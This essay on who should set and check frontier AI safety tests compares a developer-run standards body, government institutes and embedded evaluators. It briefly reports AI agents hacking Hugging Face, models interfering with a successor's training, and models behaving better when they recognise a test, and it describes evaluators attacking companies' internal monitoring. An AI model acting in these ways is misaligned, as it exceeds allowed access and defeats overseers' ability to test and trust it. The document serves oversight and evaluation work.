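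The pledges seem to have influenced the content of the laws more than whether legislators passed any. The frameworks that SB 53 requires are close to what companies had promised at Seoul, while the strictest parts of SB 1047 did not survive. Legislators can use a voluntary practice as a convenient minimum, but companies can also present it as the most that is reasonable. This is a milder form of displacement than the critics describe, and the cuts to SB 53 also had other causes, especially the need for the governor's signature.

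The accord has not ended demand for legislation so far. LaCasse reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have published new statements on what AI regulation should look like, and that Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates has asked Congress for a separate AI regulator and compulsory safety disclosures. The new Congress meets in January 2027, just as the last deadlines fall due. If the companies meet them, opponents of a law can argue that self-policing works, even though no audit has to be finished by then. Legislators could test that argument by asking each company for its auditor's name, the date of the first report and permission to read it.

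## Who should set and check the shared tests?

The six companies that signed the White House accord have until 31 December 2026 to hire outside auditors, but nobody has settled which tests those auditors should use or who decides whether an auditor is competent. Developers could make these decisions through a body of their own or leave them to a government institute. Independent evaluators could also work inside the companies and observe models during training. OpenAI supported each of these ideas at some point between June and November 2026. A country could combine these approaches, which differ mainly in who pays the testers, what the testers can see and who can overrule them.

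### A standards body run by developers

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called on 14 July 2026 for an American-led standards body that would create tests of frontier models' abilities in sensitive areas such as hacking. He had already discussed the idea with the White House, European officials and rival developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026). He wanted the federal government to oversee the body. Under his plan, a model would have to pass the body's assessment before a company could deploy it in the United States, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action*.

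There is a good case for letting developers do much of this work. Their engineers know a lot about how models fail, and they could replace a test as soon as it became too easy. Hassabis thought industry should provide most of the funding, because the body would need top specialists and a lot of computing power. A common test would make results easier to compare than the government institutes' reading scores were. Rivals also have some reason to watch one another, since a lax assessment could let a competitor release a model early.

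Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing a standards body before Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the plan three days later. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies now planned to set up the body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027.

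Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). They now plan a new body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The reports do not describe any powers to enforce those standards.

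That is a large change from the July proposal. Hassabis's body could have kept a dangerous model off the American market, while a private body can only ask its members to comply.

### What FINRA can do that a private body cannot

The developers followed the example of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy) describes FINRA as a self-regulatory organisation supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, and funded by industry. But federal law requires nearly all brokers that deal with the public to belong to it.

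| | FINRA | A private AI standards body |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | A firm generally cannot serve the public without it | A developer can refuse to join, or leave |
| Rules | Most need the SEC's approval | Members decide |
| Information | Can demand records and testimony from members | Only what members agree to provide |
| Penalties | Fines, suspensions and bans from the industry | Loss of membership, or penalties that members accept by contract |
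| Appeals | To the SEC, then a federal court | Whatever the members set up |

Contracts could provide some of the missing enforcement power. Members could agree to admit auditors and to pay a penalty if they refuse, and a hospital or an insurer could insist on certified models. But a developer that expected to fail an assessment could still withdraw before the auditors arrived, if the contract allowed it.

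In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA, the private body that oversees US brokerage firms, from expelling one firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. If Congress let a private body block AI models, a government agency might likewise have to review each decision to block one.

### What antitrust law allows rivals to agree

American antitrust law also limits what competitors can promise one another. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some of these agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal without considering their benefits. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

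An agreement among developers on how to measure hacking ability would probably fall under the rule of reason and be fairly easy to defend. An agreement not to release any model above a certain score would be riskier. Companies that jointly hold back a product are restricting output, which courts regard as a typical antitrust violation, and a safety motive may not protect them. Antitrust law therefore most hinders agreement on what must happen after a dangerous result, where agreement is already hardest.

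The Standards Authority could avoid some of the risk by publishing a test and a threshold and letting each company decide separately what to do, including whether to release its model.

Legal uncertainty can deter companies even from cooperation that a court would allow. Felstead suggests that this may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025. He proposes several remedies:

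- Congress could extend the law that protects joint research, which now excludes agreements to restrict output, to cover temporary pauses that a specific danger triggers.
- It could copy the antitrust exemption that it created in 2015 for sharing information about cyber threats.
- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could replace the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024.
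- Companies could ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan in advance.

Developers might also be able to agree on pauses without fear of an antitrust lawsuit if Congress gave an agency the power to supervise AI standards. In 1975 the Supreme Court ruled that antitrust law did not apply to the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions, because Congress had given the SEC similar power over them. The prospect of similar protection gave developers a practical reason to want federal oversight, apart from making their rivals join.

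Smaller developers also have reason to worry about an agreement among the largest. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports. He said he accepted the need for guardrails and that the dispute was over who writes them. If certification cost every developer $20 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion and 10% for one earning $200 million. Gomez has a commercial interest in this complaint, but it is a sound reason to scale fees to revenue and give smaller companies a vote.

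Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised it. The developers can reply that they asked for government oversight first. This makes it harder to dismiss their plan as a delaying tactic, although a private body could still give legislators an excuse to wait. If the three companies keep asking for a law after the body opens, that would be a good sign of their sincerity.

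### A government institute

A government institute need not depend on developers for money, can draw on secret knowledge about weapons and foreign hackers, and can pass its findings to officials with legal powers. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the government's main institution for evaluating frontier models. It also wanted federal rules modelled on the laws of California, New York and Illinois to replace state rules, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

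#### The unpublished American framework

CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that the White House issued an executive order asking companies to share previews of powerful models with the government before release. Officials finished a voluntary testing framework by the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

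By then a coalition of groups from the left and right had called for the framework to be published. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had seen it, but officials had mostly left out open-source developers. A company that knows the tests can prepare for them, so keeping the framework from its smaller rivals gives it an advantage that has nothing to do with safety.

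The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the records. It received 132 pages, from which the public learned very little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to produce key documents despite its September agreement with the group.

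Some secrecy about the test questions is reasonable, but it doesn't justify hiding who runs the tests, how long they take or what happens when a model fails. AISI's reports on its hacking tests show that a government can disclose much more.

#### Independence from politicians

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the White House had become involved in the work of the testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The centre is meant to be an independent division of the Commerce Department, but according to the AP story, its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026).

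This could have an innocent reason, such as a need for quick technical advice after the summer's hacking incidents. The report is not evidence that anyone changed a test result. But an informal arrangement may leave no record of what the White House asked for. President Trump had dismissed warnings about AI risk as "hoaxes" in September, so a tester with an alarming result might hesitate to send it to his office. A formal rule could help, for instance by requiring CAISSI to publish a summary of every completed test and log any request to change one.

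The British institute, AISI, is not independent of politicians either, since it is part of a government department. Its international standing has grown. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) reports that in December 2025 the network of government institutes made AISI its coordinator and dropped "safety" from the network's name to reflect a "re-focus" of its priorities. AISI's main advantage over CAISI is that it regularly publishes its work, which would make political interference easier to notice. Its main weakness is that no British AI law obliges developers to give it access, so a developer that disliked its reports could stop cooperating.

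#### Stopping a model

A testing institute normally only advises, but other parts of government may be able to act on its advice. ITPro notes that the White House temporarily banned exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models over security concerns. An export ban is a crude way to enforce safety standards because it does not restrict domestic use. If officials do not publish their criteria, the developer may also struggle to tell what it must fix.

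ARI, an American advocacy group, has proposed a more orderly system in which developers would undergo government-directed examinations and tell the government in confidence how far they had automated their own research. If a serious threat remained, the government could ask a court to block a model's development, internal use or release. A judge would then have to hear the developer's side, which offers some protection against an official who wants to punish a company for political reasons. The court process might be slow, so the government would need a way to get a temporary order within days.

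### Evaluators who work inside the companies

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. These "embedded evaluators" would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step immediately and called on governments to require it of other developers.

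Amodei had become convinced that AI was speeding up its own development, and that developers had to slow down enough for safety work to keep pace. He was also alarmed when a group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Companies cannot trust one another to slow down unless somebody can verify it, and he regards embedded evaluators as the key to verifying it.

Outside evaluators used to test models mostly in their final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm while only its developer is using it, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the developer's practices, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the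 model. A model that recognises a test may also behave better during it.

There is some evidence that inside access works. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reports that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems in early 2026 and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another non-profit, did the same at OpenAI that autumn. Nobody could have found these weaknesses by testing a finished model from outside.

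#### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done

Anthropic first announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture, in which each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that there is no settled way to fund them. In October, Anthropic began giving METR access, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026). It is also working with SecureBio and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

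Anthropic says evaluators should neither own shares in the company they assess nor depend on it financially. METR meets this standard better than Accenture, which earns money by helping businesses adopt AI and so has more reason to stay on good terms with developers.

OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same "employee level" access on 12 September. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas that outside assessors should cover and seven principles for their work, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). One principle would give the company time to fix problems before publication. This is sensible if the period is short and fixed, but without a limit, a company could postpone bad news until after a release.

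On 16 November, OpenAI announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares the largest team whose terms are public with METR's team at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Length | Continuing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months |
| Access | Similar to an employee's, with company equipment and internal tools | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and staff |
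| Publication | METR publishes its conclusions, and Anthropic has no veto | Two public reports |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require some, for sensitive information | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

The details about METR come from Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that Apollo's team is allowed to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This right is valuable because it lets readers see which questions the evaluators could not answer.

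NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, although he praises the choice of evaluators and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to let them in. As an example of the restrictions, he quotes a rule that Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The rule keeps rumours out of the reports, but it could also exclude an employee's private doubts, which may be the only sign of a problem that nobody has written down.

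The other pilots are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks resembles contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

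#### Can they be independent?

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responds that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and enforces the requirement with heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he expects evaluators who earn a fifth as much to eventually apply for them. He thinks a closer comparison is Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts.

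The argument about pay is partly right. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the first half of 2026 and the weeks after it, enough to pay 177 people $400,000 for a year if it spent nothing on computing. It can compete for junior staff, but not for engineers whom companies offer tens of millions of dollars. Karpf's remedy, a legal duty to admit evaluators, would not make them independent if the developer could still pick them. Enron was already required by law to have an audit, but it chose and paid the auditor.

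SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues more specifically that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants them. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared building that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify it. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said it had not intended to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight.

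METR has nevertheless criticised its host. In November it reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and said that the company had understated how much its AI progress was accelerating. This is evidence against the fear that METR would only praise Anthropic. But readers could not check all of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), including most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that this evidence could help other developers move faster.

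A company's power to end an evaluator's access may be a bigger problem than money or friendship, because it can silence even an evaluator who cares only about the public. Suppose a team finds a fault, and publishing it would prevent 3 units of harm. If the team keeps its access, it expects to prevent 10 units of harm in later years. If publishing brings a 40% chance of losing that access, the expected loss is 4 units, so the team does more good by staying quiet. If the company cannot end the access, the team can publish without risking its later work.

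Amodei has since moved closer to his critics. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace of development overall. Karpf would still object that companies should not design their own regulation, and that Amodei's proposals tend to suit Anthropic. These objections give legislators reason to examine each proposal closely, but a rule that suits Anthropic can still protect the public.

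### Dividing the work

| | Developers' own body | Government institute | Evaluators inside companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Weak, if members fund and govern it | Free of company money, but exposed to politicians | Outside staff, but the company chooses them and can end their access |
| Access | Whatever members agree to share | Usually models shortly before release, if developers cooperate | Training, internal use and staff, within agreed limits |
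| Expertise | Probably the broadest | Strong on security threats, though pay may limit hiring | Strong, but in very small teams |
| Public disclosure | Not yet known | Good at AISI, poor for the American framework | Public reports with redactions |
| Power to stop a release | None over outsiders, and antitrust law discourages joint pauses | None of its own, though other agencies may act | None |

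Each arrangement suits a different part of the job. Developers are well placed to design tests and keep them up to date. Embedded evaluators can best check whether a company ran the tests honestly and whether anything went wrong before the final version. How much risk the public should bear is a political choice that engineers have no special authority to make, so a government should set the thresholds and decide what happens when a model crosses one.

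This division would bring AI testing closer to the real FINRA, where industry writes the rules and a public agency approves them. Congress could start from Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that the act's full title includes "Independent Evaluation".

A law could also have developers pay into a common fund, much as New York will charge them for administering its disclosure rules. A public agency could then choose the evaluators, pay them from the fund and assign them to companies. Evaluators would have no reason to please a particular developer to keep the work. The agency might still favour evaluators who suit the government of the day, so it should publish its reasons for appointing or removing them.

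Developers could fix the weakest part of the present arrangement without waiting for Congress. Anthropic and OpenAI could each promise evaluators access for a fixed term, such as two years, and let them publish their findings immediately if the company ends that access early.
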